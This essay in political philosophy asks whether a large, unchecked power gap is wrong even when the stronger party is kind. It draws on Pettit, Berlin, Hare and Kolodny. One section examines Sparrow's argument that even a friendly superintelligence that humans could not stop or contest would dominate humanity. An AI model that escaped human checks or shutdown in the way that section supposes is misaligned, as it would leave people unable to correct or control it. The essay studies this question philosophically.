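# Is Creating a Far More Powerful Party Wrong Because of the Power Gap Itself?

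## The question and the distinctions it needs

The kind slaveholder is a standard example in moral and political philosophy for asking whether having great power over another person is wrong even if the holder never uses it to do harm. A slaveholder owns a man and has a legal right to command, confine or sell him. The slaveholder likes the man and, throughout the man's life, gives him no orders, never harms him, and lets him work, marry and travel as he chooses. Many philosophers think something is still wrong here. Others think slavery is wrong because of what slaveholders do or are likely to do, so nothing is wrong in a case that leaves all of that out.

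The example goes back to the Romans, who, as Pettit (2026) recalls in *Domination and Subordination*, saw the slave as the model of an unfree person, however much latitude the master allowed. Philip Pettit, a philosopher at Princeton, is a leading defender of republicanism, the school of political thought (unrelated to any Republican party) that defines freedom as the absence of domination. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, a critique of Pettit, Simpson (2017) describes a benevolent master who allows her slave to do as he wants. He does it, but "only by her leave".

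The question applies beyond slavery. It arises wherever one party is so much stronger than another that the weaker one lives as it does only with the stronger one's permission, as a wife does in a country whose law gives husbands authority over their wives. It also arises for anyone about to create such a powerful party, such as the founders of a state or the builders of a superintelligence, an artificial system that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all domains. If the difference in power is wrong apart from its effects, then the makers would be responsible for a wrong even if the stronger party were guaranteed to behave well.

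### Four meanings of "power"

Arguments about the slaveholder easily go astray because "power" can mean at least four things. A single furniture workshop has examples of them all.

A power gap is a large difference between two parties in what each can do to the other, whether or not anyone uses that power. It is distinct from a gap in ability. Suppose one cabinetmaker is twice as fast as the man at the next bench, and far more exact. This gap in ability gives him no power over his neighbour. If he is also big enough to knock his neighbour down, there is a power gap as well.

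The foreman has power over the cabinetmakers because he sets their shifts, which determines what they can do with their week. But a union contract limits his decisions, and a worker who objects can get them reversed.

The owner of the workshop can fire anyone, at any time, for any reason, and nobody can appeal. This is uncontrolled power, meaning power to interfere that the person subject to it cannot check. To interfere is to intentionally remove, worsen or misrepresent one of someone's options, or to credibly threaten to do so. Older writers called such power "arbitrary", which misleads modern readers because the word now suggests caprice. Pettit uses it to mean only that the power is unchecked. The owner may be the most reasonable person in town, and does not mind what posters the cabinetmakers put up at election time.

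Then one year the owner does mind, and tells a cabinetmaker to take his poster down or lose his job. The town has no other employer. This is compulsion, which means using superior power to make someone do or accept something, by force, by threat or because no alternative exists.

A power gap and uncontrolled power can each exist without the other. A bailiff who evicts a tenant compels him to leave, but a court backs the eviction and the tenant could have contested it there. Two equally fast gunslingers have no power gap between them, yet either could kill the other at will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) includes this second example, which is Andreas Schmidt's, among many others. Another is Matthew Kramer's gentle giant, who could overpower anyone he meets but never does. Critics of republicanism use the giant to argue that if the mere ability to overpower people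 were domination, every strong pedestrian would dominate the weaker people around him. An obvious reply is that the giant lives among police and courts, so he has considerable ability to hurt people but little uncontrolled power over them.

The slaveholder's case is nearly the reverse of the giant's. He may be old and frail, and the man he owns could perhaps beat him in a fight. The slaveholder's power comes from the law and from neighbours who will enforce it, so emancipation would end it quickly without making anyone physically stronger. The story may still involve compulsion, because if the man may not leave, the slaveholder is compelling him to stay, however pleasant the house. A strict version of the example therefore has to let the man leave too, while the slaveholder keeps the right to fetch him back.

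### Two accounts of freedom

On one well-known account of freedom, the man in the strict version is already free. Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the printed form of a 1958 lecture, describes "negative" freedom as the area within which a person can act without obstruction by others. Only other people can reduce that area, so someone who cannot jump ten feet into the air lacks an ability but is not unfree. Every option has to be open, including those he has no wish to take, since otherwise a prisoner could free himself by learning to like his cell. But it makes no difference who could close them. Berlin accepts that a liberal-minded despot might therefore allow his subjects a great deal of this freedom, and a democracy might allow its citizens less, because liberty in this sense concerns "the area of control, not … its source". Republicans consider this the flaw in the account.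 Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, imagines someone who finds all the doors open, but with a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at his own discretion. Freedom as non-domination requires that the doors be open and that there be no such doorkeeper. Berlin thought the wish to be one's own ruler might be as deep as the wish for a free area of action, and perhaps older, but he considered it a wish for something else. He also allowed that his despot might be unjust, so one can agree with him about what "freedom" means and still think that the slaveholder wrongs the man.

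### Wrong in itself and wrong because of effects

Clark (1985), in *Slaves and Citizens*, summarises a thought experiment by R. M. Hare, a utilitarian who judged institutions by how well or badly they make people's lives go. In the imaginary land of Juba, a benevolent elite runs slave plantations for the good of all, without cruel punishments, and the free but impoverished citizens of a neighbouring island regularly ask to become slaves there. Hare concluded that it would be right to leave slavery in Juba alone. He thought slavery was wrong because in practice it would generally increase misery. He considered Juba unlikely for the same reason, since human nature would probably keep masters from treating their slaves humanely, and owning people would gradually corrupt the masters.

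For Hare, then, slavery is instrumentally wrong, meaning wrong because of its effects. Applied to power gaps in general, his approach gives the outcome view, on which a gap matters morally only through its actual or expected effects. The opposing claim is that some power gaps are intrinsically wrong, meaning wrong apart from any harm they cause or risk. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done wrong, and the danger to other people is enough to explain why. So the fact that the slaveholder never hurt the man does not by itself show that the wrong is intrinsic, because the risk of harm may explain it.

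Wrongs also differ in weight. A pro tanto wrong always counts against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it, whereas a decisive wrong makes the act wrong whatever else counts in its favor. Breaking a promise to meet a friend is a pro tanto wrong, and most people would do it to drive an injured stranger to hospital. Berlin finds a pro tanto view of coercion in John Stuart Mill and the classical liberals, for whom all coercion is bad as such, though people may have to use it to prevent greater evils. Pettit allows that domination in any choice may be pro tanto bad, but he reserves theφrase "indubitably objectionable" for domination that affects a person's basic liberties. These are the choices that matter most for a flourishing life in a given society, such as speaking, associating with others and moving house.

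The two distinctions are independent. An act can be wrong in itself but only slightly, and risk alone can be enough to rule an act out, such as testing a reactor by switching off its cooling. So even if an argument showed that power gaps are wrong in themselves, creating one might still be permissible, depending on how serious the wrong is and what good the gap would do.

### The matched-worlds test

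Philosophers who want to know whether a feature matters in itself often compare two cases that differ only in that feature. James Rachels compared killing with letting die this way, using a pair of cases that *The Significance of Value Additivity* retells. In each case, a man sets out to drown his innocent cousin. One man drowns him, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by until he is dead. Neither man seems worse than the other, and Rachels concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance.

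For power gaps, the comparison needs matched worlds, which are two imagined worlds alike in every event, experience and risk, only one of which contains the gap. In one world the slaveholder owns the man. In the other the same two people are neighbours and equals before the law, and the man's days go by in just the same way. The man must not know that anyone owns him, or his unease would be an experience that his double lacks. Republicans can accept that condition, because Pettit holds that people can be subject to another's power without knowing it, and may find out only afterwards. The simplest way to match the risks is to stipulate that the slaveholder has no chance of turning cruel. Anyone who finds this too strange can give him a one-in-a-thousand chance each year, and give the man's double the same yearly chance of a disease that causes equal suffering. The question is then whether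 the owned man has a complaint that his double does not have.

Republicans think that he has. On Pettit's view, as Simpson explains it, it is enough that the doorkeeper can shut the door, however unlikely he is to do so. According to Goldwater, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a rival account of freedom, hold that the unfreedom of slaves depends on how likely interference is. Since the chance of interference here is set at zero, the two men are equally free on that account.

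People do not reliably imagine what a story tells them to imagine. In *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues (2018) ran seven studies of hypothetical dilemmas with 968 participants. Even when told explicitly that an action would have a particular result, participants substituted their own estimates of its likelihood, and those estimates influenced their moral judgments. Shou and Song, in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, found something similar in two experiments modelled on a pair of cases in which one can save several people from a runaway trolley, either by throwing a switch or by pushing a man off a footbridge. Participants gave the outcomes different probabilities in the two cases, and their moral choices correlated with those probabilities.

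Applying these trolley results to slaveholders requires a short inference. Everyone knows something about how real slaveholders behaved, so a reader who is told that this one will stay kind for life is apt to imagine him losing his temper, going bankrupt and having to sell the man, or dying and leaving him to a nephew. Hare invented the kindest slaveholders he could, and even he did not expect them to stay kind. People's discomfort with the example may therefore partly be a prediction that the man will eventually be harmed, which the outcome view can explain. The discomfort could still be correct, but it is weak evidence that unused power matters in itself. Republicans need to give a reason why it should matter, beyond an example in which it seems to.

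Shelly Kagan makes the more theoretical objection that such comparisons rely on a hidden assumption that value is additive, which means roughly that a feature that adds nothing in one setting adds nothing in any. But a power gap might be harmless between two strangers who never meet and wrong between two people who share a house. If Kagan is right, a pair of worlds in which the gap made no moral difference would not show that it never does, though a pair in which it did would still refute the outcome view, provided the worlds really matched.

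### Two possible wrongdoers

If the owned man has a complaint, it is most obviously against the slaveholder, who could free him tomorrow and chooses not to. A husband under an unequal marriage law, however, cannot give up his power over his wife. Pettit observes that he may wish he did not have it, yet she still depends on his goodwill. He can promise never to use it, but he cannot repeal the law, and nobody can enforce his promise. If anyone has done wrong in this case, it is more likely the legislators who gave him the power and those who keep the law in force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for both kinds of complaint, against the dominator and against the institutions that make domination possible.

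The difference matters most when someone creates the stronger party from scratch. A being created with overwhelming power did not choose to have it, and may have done nothing wrong if it never misuses that power. But its creators could still have wronged everyone now living under it.

### Four answers

Republicans hold that unchecked power over a person is wrong even when its holder is kind, because the person subject to it can choose only by permission. Niko Kolodny, a philosopher who shares much of the republicans' outlook, holds instead that the wrong is subordination, which means ranking socially below another person in power, authority or regard. A third view is that the stronger party does wrong only when it compels someone who cannot resist to do or accept something. Defenders of the outcome view hold that a power gap is objectionable only so far as it does harm or makes harm likely.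 On their view, there would be nothing to object to if a slaveholder were certain to stay kind and his slave lived as well as any free man.

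## The view that unchecked power is wrong even in kind hands

The republican case against the kind slaveholder starts from a definition of domination. In *Republicanism*, the first book-length modern statement of the view, Pettit (1997) holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make.

### Capacity, arbitrariness and choice

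Because the definition uses the word "capacity", domination depends on what the stronger party can do. Pettit distinguishes two ways of controlling someone's choice. An active controller blocks an option, or would block it as soon as the other person tried to take it. A standby controller leaves every option open but could block one if she came to want to. The workshop owner who did not mind election posters was on standby, and he became active in the year he began to mind. Republicans think he dominated the cabinetmakers all along. The stronger party must know that he has the power, however. In his latest paper, Pettit argues that someone unaware of his means of interfering is strictly unable to interfere. On that view, a man who has unknowingly inherited his neighbour's house begins to dominate her only when he learns of the will.

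Offering a reward that a person can turn down is not interference, because it only adds an option. But Pettit thinks a reward nobody can refuse reduces freedom just as a penalty does. So a benefactor who changes people's lives for the better without letting them decline is interfering with them, even if they are glad of it.

Pettit explained "on an arbitrary basis" in 1997 by calling an act arbitrary when the agent could choose it or not at pleasure, and nothing forced the choice to track the interests of the people affected as they themselves judged those interests. A kind master tracks his slave's interests, and may even ask the slave what they are, but nothing forces him to, so his acts still count as arbitrary. The word "arbitrary" nevertheless made it natural to think that power used for good ends is not arbitrary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Pettit's later switch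 to "uncontrolled" wise for that reason.

Simpson illustrates control with a drinker who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When the drinker asks for the key and the friend makes him wait, the friend interferes with him but does not dominate him, because the drinker set the terms. If the friend kept the key simply because he thought it best for the drinker, the friend would be dominating him.

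The phrase "certain choices" means that domination can cover some parts of a life and not others. An employer may have unchecked power over what his staff say about politics but none over where they worship. The phrase also helps separate serious cases from trivial ones, such as the uncontrolled power of whoever reaches a café first to take the last free seat. Pettit is mainly concerned with the basic liberties, which he says must be choices that everyone can exercise at the same time and still enjoy. Addressing a meeting whenever one likes cannot be a basic liberty, because it would be worthless if everyone talked at once. Rules about taking turns make speaking at meetings a liberty that everyone can have.

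### Why kindness makes no difference

One of Pettit's favourite examples is Nora, the wife in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald dotes on her and lets her do nearly everything she wants, but the law and custom of the time give him authority over her. Pettit thinks Torvald still dominates her. Torvald's affection explains why he does not use his power, but he has as much power as a husband who dislikes his wife. Simpson quotes Pettit as saying that freedom requires "independency of the will of others, even the goodwill of others".

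On this view, Torvald would still dominate Nora even if he became convinced that interfering with her was wrong. Pettit argues, in a passage Simpson also quotes, that a person with that conviction may still come to prefer interfering, out of weakness of will or malice, and that only external checks can contain his domination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans deny that self-restraint by the powerful reduces domination at all.

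Pettit gives two reasons to worry about someone who could interfere in a person's life. One is the chance that he will, which is a worry of the same kind as illness or bad weather. The other is that he has the power to interfere, which remains a reason to worry however unlikely he is to use it. In the matched worlds, the owned man and his double face the same yearly chance of suffering, so the first reason applies equally to both. Only the owned man lives under somebody's power, so on the republican view he has an extra complaint. A defender of the outcome view can fairly reply that Pettit has so far only given that complaint a name.

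Some writers who share much of the republican outlook think it neglects character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the work of one of them, Melvin Rogers, who draws on David Walker, Maria W. Stewart and other nineteenth-century black American writers who opposed white supremacy. On Rogers's reading, they wanted white Americans to give up arbitrary power over black people and also to change their view of black people's worth. A law can stop a man from harming neighbours he despises without making him respect them. This is a good reason to doubt that external checks are enough, but it does not support relying on good character instead, because Rogers thinks the checks are necessary too.

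### Flattery and wanting less

To show that the extra complaint is real, Pettit extends an argument that Berlin began and uses it against him. Thomas Hobbes held that an obstacle makes a person unfree only if it stops him doing what he wants. Berlin's counterexample is a prisoner who learns to like his cell but is still unfree.

Pettit thinks Berlin should have gone further. If freedom were only the absence of interference, a slave could become free by flattering his master until the master stopped interfering. Pettit finds it absurd that anyone could become free "by cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet" (quoted in Simpson). The slave's master still has power over him, so being liked no more frees him than wanting less frees a prisoner. Pettit concludes that a choice is free only if it is open whatever the chooser prefers and whatever anyone else prefers that he should do.

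Unlike the prisoner who has come to love his cell, the slave who has charmed his master really can walk out of the gate. Berlin could say that the flatterer has gained some freedom but lost his dignity. Carter and Kramer have a further reply, because they measure freedom by the combinations of actions open to a person. The flatterer can go to market or be rude to his master, but he cannot do both, so he is less free than a neighbour who can. This explanation of what is bad about having to flatter someone does not rely on unused power.

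It does not explain what is wrong with a master who would stay kind however rude the slave was. Pettit's argument does not help much there either, because a slave with such a master has no need to flatter him, so the absurdity Pettit points to never arises. The argument works best against ordinary masters, whose goodwill takes some effort to keep.

### The eyeball test

No law can make interference impossible, so republicans need a standard for how much protection is enough. Pettit proposes the eyeball test, which people pass when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere with them. Pettit adds that people's feelings do not settle whether they pass. A timid woman who fears a neighbour with no power over her still passes, while a defiant slave who stares his master down fails because he has good reason to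 be afraid, even though he is not. Deferring to someone whose affection or patronage he hopes to win does not make a man less free.

The test allows a good deal of inequality. Pettit writes that some citizens may travel by private aeroplane while others take the bus, provided that all are equally secure in their liberty to travel. But he expects that a society would need considerable redistribution to pass, because people who are hungry or homeless may have to accept whatever terms a philanthropist or an exploiter offers them. Not all the protection has to come from law. Pettit thinks social norms, or the prospect of being slighted or ostracised, may be enough to keep richer people from using certain powers. He can count these as protection, but not a rich person's generosity, because they do not depend on the rich person's own will.

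### How contestation ends domination

On Pettit's view, domination ends when the weaker party has an effective way to object. In 1997 he wrote that a decision need not be arbitrary if the people it affects can more or less effectively contest it when it does not answer to their interests or ideas. The union contract that binds the foreman in the furniture workshop gives workers that ability, but a suggestion box that the manager is free to ignore would not.

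The state is the hard case because a state strong enough to protect people against private masters is probably strong enough to be a master itself. Pettit argues in *On the People's Terms* that state coercion does not dominate citizens who have an equal share in controlling it. He describes several forms of control. The rule of law, the separation of powers and entrenched rights limit in advance what officials can do. Courts, an independent press and the freedom to protest let people challenge what officials have done, and elections let people replace many of them. As Simpson explains, the people's readiness to resist a government that stops responding to them, by revolution if necessary, backs up all these controls.

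In Pettit's view, a citizen can be free without getting all the laws she wants. A shopkeeper who opposed a new tax, for example, still has to pay it. Pettit's "tough-luck test" for such cases is whether she can see the tax as bad luck under a system that responds to her as much as to anyone else, or has to conclude that a will hostile or indifferent to her interests is behind it. Even an imprisoned criminal can count as free in Pettit's sense if he lives under the same system of protection as everybody else.

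Predictable rules are not enough to prevent domination. Frank Lovett, another leading republican, once argued that power stops being arbitrary when effective and publicly known rules constrain it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that, on this view, apartheid might have ceased to dominate black South Africans if officials had strictly followed its rules, though it would still have oppressed them. Pettit's account avoids this conclusion because black South Africans had no control over the rules.

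Pettit's account has its own difficulty with control, because a single citizen in a country of fifty million controls almost nothing. A republican can say that a fair share of control is enough, but fairness is a moral notion, and the Encyclopedia points out that Pettit wanted to identify domination without first settling a moral question. Critics also raise the coalition problem, which is that people able to band together against their government could also band together against any one of their neighbours. Even so, a government that courts and voters can stop is obviously different from one that nobody can stop.

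### Sparrow's argument about superintelligence

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this view to artificial intelligence in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). He begins with a remark that *Life* magazine attributed in 1970 to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field. Minsky was speaking of a time when computers had taken control, and he said: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who worry about superintelligence have worked on what they call the Friendly AI problem, or value alignment, which is the problem of making sure that such a system would care about human interests. Sparrow argues that solving it would still leave humanity enslaved. In steps, the argument is roughly this:

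1. An agent dominates people, and so makes them unfree, if it can interfere in their choices and they cannot check it.
2. Whether the agent wishes them well makes no difference to whether it can interfere.
3. People can check an agent only if they can contest its decisions and can stop it when its reasons do not convince them.
4. A superintelligence could interfere in human choices, and could defeat any human attempt to stop it.
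5. So a superintelligence would dominate humanity.
6. A friendly superintelligence would differ from an unfriendly one in what it wanted, and not in what it could do.
7. So a friendly superintelligence would dominate humanity too.
8. The loss of human freedom is a strong reason against creating something.
9. So there is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

Sparrow assumes, as the people he is criticising do, that humans would be unable to stop a superintelligence. He does not try to prove this premise, which he calls an article of faith in their literature, and he says that he struggles to form an opinion on how likely superintelligence is. This is fair against those opponents, since someone who thinks that a superintelligence needs to be friendly because nobody could restrain it has already granted the premise. But anyone who thinks that people could keep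 working checks on such a system can reject the premise, and with it the argument.

He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though the benefits would have to be spectacular. So he concludes that creating a superintelligence would be a very serious pro tanto wrong.

Sparrow uses the comparison with pets to show that good treatment and servitude are compatible. An adored dog may roam the house freely, but only as long as its owner allows it. Sparrow adds that people would pander to a superintelligence much as dogs and cats work to please whoever feeds them, and that they might live in fear or find it hard to make plans. These are real harms, but they arise because people would suspect that their good treatment could end, so they count on the outcome view too. The argument also does not depend on a pet's inability to run its own life if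 freed. Humans would have that ability, so Sparrow's other comparison, with the subjects of a benevolent dictator, is closer.

Sparrow also uses the eyeball test. He takes it to show whether people feel dominated, and assumes that their feelings will usually be accurate. Pettit's version, which tests whether people have good reason for fear or deference, suits Sparrow's purpose better, because children raised under a gentle superintelligence might not fear it at all, and Sparrow would still want to call them unfree.

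### Three ways out

Sparrow considers three ways in which a superintelligence might have great power without dominating anyone.

A superintelligence might interfere with people only when that was in their interests. Some of Pettit's wording from 1997 seems to permit this, since he contrasted arbitrary power with power that has to track the interests of those affected. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. On his view, interference that serves people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it, and nobody could resist a superintelligence.

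A more modest machine might ask people what they wanted, listen to their deliberations, and then carry out their decisions. Sparrow thinks this idea has some merit, because people can use AI as a tool for their own ends. But a government that respects freedom has to do more than listen. Citizens who remain unconvinced must be able to stop it and, as a last resort, overthrow it. A superintelligence that consulted humanity would do so by choice and could stop whenever it liked. In Simpson's summary, Pettit similarly argues that citizens who influence the state only with its permission do not control it.

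The remaining possibility is a machine designed never to want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he still thinks people would be unfree, because the machine could harm them if it wanted to. He also doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and worries that a machine with fixed motives might hold on to a mistaken idea of human interests. People who later changed their minds about what was good for them would then have no way to make it change too. He also wonders whether something with hardwired limits on its desires would be an agent. If it were not, it could not dominate anyone on Pettit's account, because only agents can. But whoever could set or alter its limits might then have uncontrolled power over everybody else.

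### "Would not" and "could not"

The case of the machine that never wants to do harm depends on what "could" means. Imagine a prison whose guards never hit anyone. One is gentle, and another has a phobia of violence so severe that he freezes if he tries to raise his hand. Simpson notes that Pettit treats a phobia much like an external check, because it disables the person who has it. The phobic guard has no power to hit a prisoner because he would fail even if he wanted to, but the gentle guard would succeed, so he dominates the prisoners despite his gentleness.

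Another guard's upbringing has made him incapable of ever wanting to hit anyone. He would still succeed if he wanted to hit a prisoner. But he cannot want to, so, as he is, he could never hit one.

Sparrow seems to apply two standards to a machine that could destroy people but cannot want to. He first writes that people would be subject to its whims as long as it could destroy them if it wanted to. By that standard, its inability to want to makes no difference. Shortly afterwards he writes that human freedom would require a machine that could not act against human interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. By that standard, the inability is exactly what is needed. He cannot rely on both standards, because the machine fails the first and meets the second.

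The stricter standard fits Pettit's insistence that goodwill is never enough, but it has the odd result that people are unfree because of what an agent would do in a state of mind it can never be in. On the looser standard, a machine that cannot want to do harm does not dominate anyone. But then it is hard to see why extremely firm kindness that falls just short of this incapacity should count for nothing. Pettit himself says that how far someone is able to interfere depends partly on how psychologically congenial he finds intrusion, which seems to let character matter by degrees. He discounts moral conviction because weakness or malice may overcome it, but that reason does not apply to an agent incapable of either. Morgan Luck, in a reply to Sparrow, compares life under a friendly superintelligence with life under God, where the same problem arises.

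Pettit's view is most plausible when the powerful party is an ordinary person. A kind man can change after a bereavement or a bankruptcy, so the distinction between "would not" and "could not" is much clearer in his case. The view is less secure for an agent whose good behaviour is certain, which is the kind of agent that people working on the Friendly AI problem hope to build.

### What the view condemns

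On Pettit's view, superior ability is not wrong in itself. A machine that proves theorems no mathematician can follow would not dominate anyone if people could reliably refuse it permission to act and shut it down. Domination also does not require much ability. A dull immigration officer who can refuse any visa, without giving reasons or facing an appeal, has uncontrolled power over applicants much cleverer than he is. Kolodny, who thinks the deeper complaint is about being ranked beneath another person, distinguishes acceptable from objectionable power differently.

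Some abilities become power unless something checks them. Because misrepresenting an option counts as interference, a system that could only talk might still dominate its listeners if it were persuasive enough to make them believe anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Marilyn Friedman's similar example of people with a natural gift for persuasion who could talk the gullible out of their savings.

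A superintelligence that does not yet exist dominates nobody. Pettit distinguishes an agent who already has power over someone from the possibility that such an agent will appear, which should worry people only in proportion to its probability. On this view, building an unchecked superintelligence would turn a risk of domination into actual domination as soon as the system could interfere with people and knew that it could.

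## The view that the wrong is being ranked beneath another

Like the republicans, the philosopher Niko Kolodny starts from the example of a slave and his master, but he thinks they misdescribe what is wrong with the relationship. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that each person has a claim not to stand in a relation of inferiority to anyone else. On this view, the slave's complaint is that he ranks beneath another man, and the master's power matters because it helps put the slave in that position.

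Kolodny thinks the republican idea of domination conflates a worry that somebody will trespass on one's body or property with an objection to having a superior. He calls the result an "unstable amalgam" (quoted in Icardi 2025, *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*).

### The argument for a separate complaint

Kolodny argues by elimination. People can ask others to help them lead fulfilling lives, so long as the help is not too burdensome or unfair to anyone else. They can also ask others to keep off their bodies and perhaps their property. If people still hold a familiar moral conviction about a case where everybody has met both demands, something else must explain it. His main example is the state. According to Wilson's (2024) review of *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny imagines an ideal state that gives everyone all the help they can fairly claim and uses force almost entirely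 in justified defence of people's rights. Most people think that even this state owes its subjects some justification for ruling them. Kolodny's explanation is that a state puts some people above others.

Kolodny's *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* gives a smaller example, from work. A boss has good business reasons to dismiss an employee and equally good reasons to keep him, so firing him would not wrong him. Instead, the boss tells the employee he can stay if he washes the boss's car. The employee is no worse off than if he had lost his job, and nobody has touched him or his belongings, but the boss has clearly wronged him. Kolodny argues that an employee already stands beneath his boss, and can accept this only if the boss uses the position for the purposes that justify it, which do not include getting his car washed.

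Icardi replies that the boss's demand is an ordinary threat. Yesterday the employee could keep his job without washing a car and today he cannot, just as a mugger's victim can no longer keep both his money and his life. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, a set of replies to critics, says only that he fears she has misrepresented the example. They seem to use different baselines, since Icardi compares the employee's options with what he had before and Kolodny compares them with what he was entitled to. A republican can agree with Icardi and say that the boss has used unchecked power to worsen one of the employee's options. So the example may show that people can demand more than help and freedom from trespass, but it does not show that the further demand is about rank.

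Another of the workplace examples is harder for republicans to explain. A boss has some overtime to allocate and two equally deserving workers who want it. If he gives them none, neither has much to complain about. If he gives two hours to one and none to the other, the second worker has a complaint, although he is no worse off than before. Yet a driver who picks up one hitchhiker does not owe a lift to the next. Kolodny thinks the boss's favouritism is objectionable because he has power and authority over the workers. Republicans would find it hard to describe the boss as interfering when he withholds extra hours that nobody was owed.

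### Power, comparison and regard

One person can stand above another by having more power over him than he has in return. For Kolodny, this includes the power to withhold goods from someone or shape his surroundings, as well as the power to interfere with him. One person can also stand above another by having authority, by which Kolodny means only the ability to give orders that people generally follow, whether or not they have a duty to.

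A person can also have more power than another over third parties. Kolodny uses this comparison to distinguish caste from bondage. A slave has a particular master, whereas a man of low caste may have none, and perhaps no individual of higher caste could do much to him. He still ranks below each person of higher caste if other people do what that person asks and ignore him. In the replies, Kolodny imagines a country without taxis where drivers sometimes give people lifts. Because of prejudice, many drivers stop for white people and none stop for black people. No driver interferes with anybody by driving past, but white people can get lifts from their fellow citizens and black people cannot.

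The last kind of inequality is in regard, which covers respect, courtesy and willingness to serve a person's interests. Kolodny objects to such differences only when they are unmerited, so applauding a better violinist does not wrong a mediocre one. Unequal regard can exist without any difference in power. Suppose the law sets harsher and more condemnatory penalties for assaulting white people than for assaulting black people, but both deter equally well. Black people are as safe as white people and as able to do what they want, but the law is still an insult to them. A theory concerned only with power to interfere would need another principle to explain what is wrong with this law.

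Pettit accepts that Kolodny has identified a real complaint, but denies that it is the one republicans were trying to describe. He argues that people in servitude mainly object to being vulnerable to their masters, and only secondarily to the low rank that follows once everyone knows they are vulnerable. He cites Jake Zuehl's remark that slavery and caste are wrong for many reasons at once. If Zuehl is right, the example of slavery can't settle the dispute for either side. The law with unequal penalties is better evidence for Kolodny, because that example does not involve one person's power over another.

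### What makes a hierarchy acceptable

Some hierarchies seem harmless, and Kolodny lists "tempering factors" that make an inequality count for less, or for nothing. The inequality may be brief, as when a buyer who has to accept a bad price on one market day may be able to set the price on the next. It may be confined to one place, like a flight attendant's authority on an aircraft. It may also be limited to one subject, as when a teacher can set a student an essay but cannot choose the student's friends. The person lower down may be able to leave at little cost, or the two people may be equals in some other recognised relationship, such as citizenship. Slavery has none of these features. It lasts for life, covers everything a person does and allows no exit.

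The state does badly on this list too. It is permanent, it reaches into most of life, and a person who leaves one state has to live in another. Kolodny therefore adds conditions for public office. An office must exist for impersonal reasons, meaning reasons that give no extra weight to anyone's interests because they are his own. Its holder must use no more discretion than those reasons require, so an official does wrong by taking a bribe to choose between two equally acceptable options. Officials should also live under their own decisions and answer to the people subject to them, and those people should have equal opportunity to influence what officials decide. The first two conditions separate the office from the person who holds it, so a taxpayer is subject to the office of tax inspector, which is not a person he could rank beneath.

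Pettit asks whether something must force officials to meet these conditions or whether it is enough that they choose to. If choice is enough, a king could cure subordination by governing scrupulously, though republicans would still call his subjects unfree. Kolodny does not settle the question, but Pettit finds passages that suggest choice is enough. Kolodny also leaves open whether equal influence is strictly required.

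Kolodny belongs to a wider movement, relational egalitarianism, which holds that equality is mainly about how people stand towards one another and only secondarily about how much each has. Pettit sees a link between this view and his own eyeball test. Elizabeth Anderson's 1999 article "What Is the Point of Equality?" did much to drive the movement, and Samuel Scheffler is another of its leading defenders. Unlike some relational egalitarians, Kolodny thinks hierarchy is bad in itself, not merely because it gets in the way of a valuable relationship between equals. On his view, two people who will never be friends can still object to one ranking below the other. Wilson agrees that hierarchy is bad in itself, but thinks Kolodny undervalues equal relationships, which assure people that others will not try to subordinate them in future.

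### Whether the weaker party has to know

Pettit's main criticism is that subordination depends too much on what people think and feel. Domination can go unnoticed, but on Pettit's reading of Kolodny, subordination exists only where the difference in power registers with the people concerned in one of three ways. The stronger party may exercise the power. He may endorse it, for instance by welcoming it, accepting gifts meant to placate him, or wanting others to think more highly of him because of it. Or the weaker party may submit, by fearing the power, feeling grateful that the other does not use it, or acting as if he felt these things.

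Pettit adds that when the stronger party exercises or endorses his power, the weaker party must "presumably" register it. Kolodny's words give this addition little support. In the passages Pettit quotes, a person endorses his power if he welcomes it or wants the other to submit to it, and he can do both without telling anyone. According to the workplace paper, inferiority can consist in one person having more power over another than the other has over him. The paper requires the relation to be ongoing, involve a ranking and hold between natural persons, but it does not require the lower party to know about it.

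The two readings disagree about hidden power. Suppose a family secretly owns every business in a town and decides who gets work there, while the townspeople believe the employers are unconnected. On Pettit's reading, nobody in the town is subordinate to the family until the local newspaper reveals this. On Kolodny's wording, they were subordinate all along, because the family was exercising its power over them. The second answer is more believable, since a man who read the story would think he had already spent twenty years beneath the family.

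Pettit thinks that, because attitudes matter to subordination on Kolodny's view, either party could end it without any change in the law, the stronger by refusing to use or endorse his power and the weaker by becoming indifferent or defiant. It would be enough for Nora that Torvald was full of goodwill and perhaps regretted his authority over her, and people who stayed submissive would have only themselves to blame. This would be a serious objection to Kolodny, but it does not follow from the conditions as Pettit reports them. Any one of the three conditions is enough for subordination, so ending it means removing all three. Torvald's regrets do not free Nora if she goes on feeling grateful to him, and a slave's defiance does not end his subordination while his master keeps giving orders. The conditions do have the odd implication that Nora's gratitude alone would keep her beneath Torvald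 even if he had sincerely renounced his power, and it is hard to see what she could then complain of in him.

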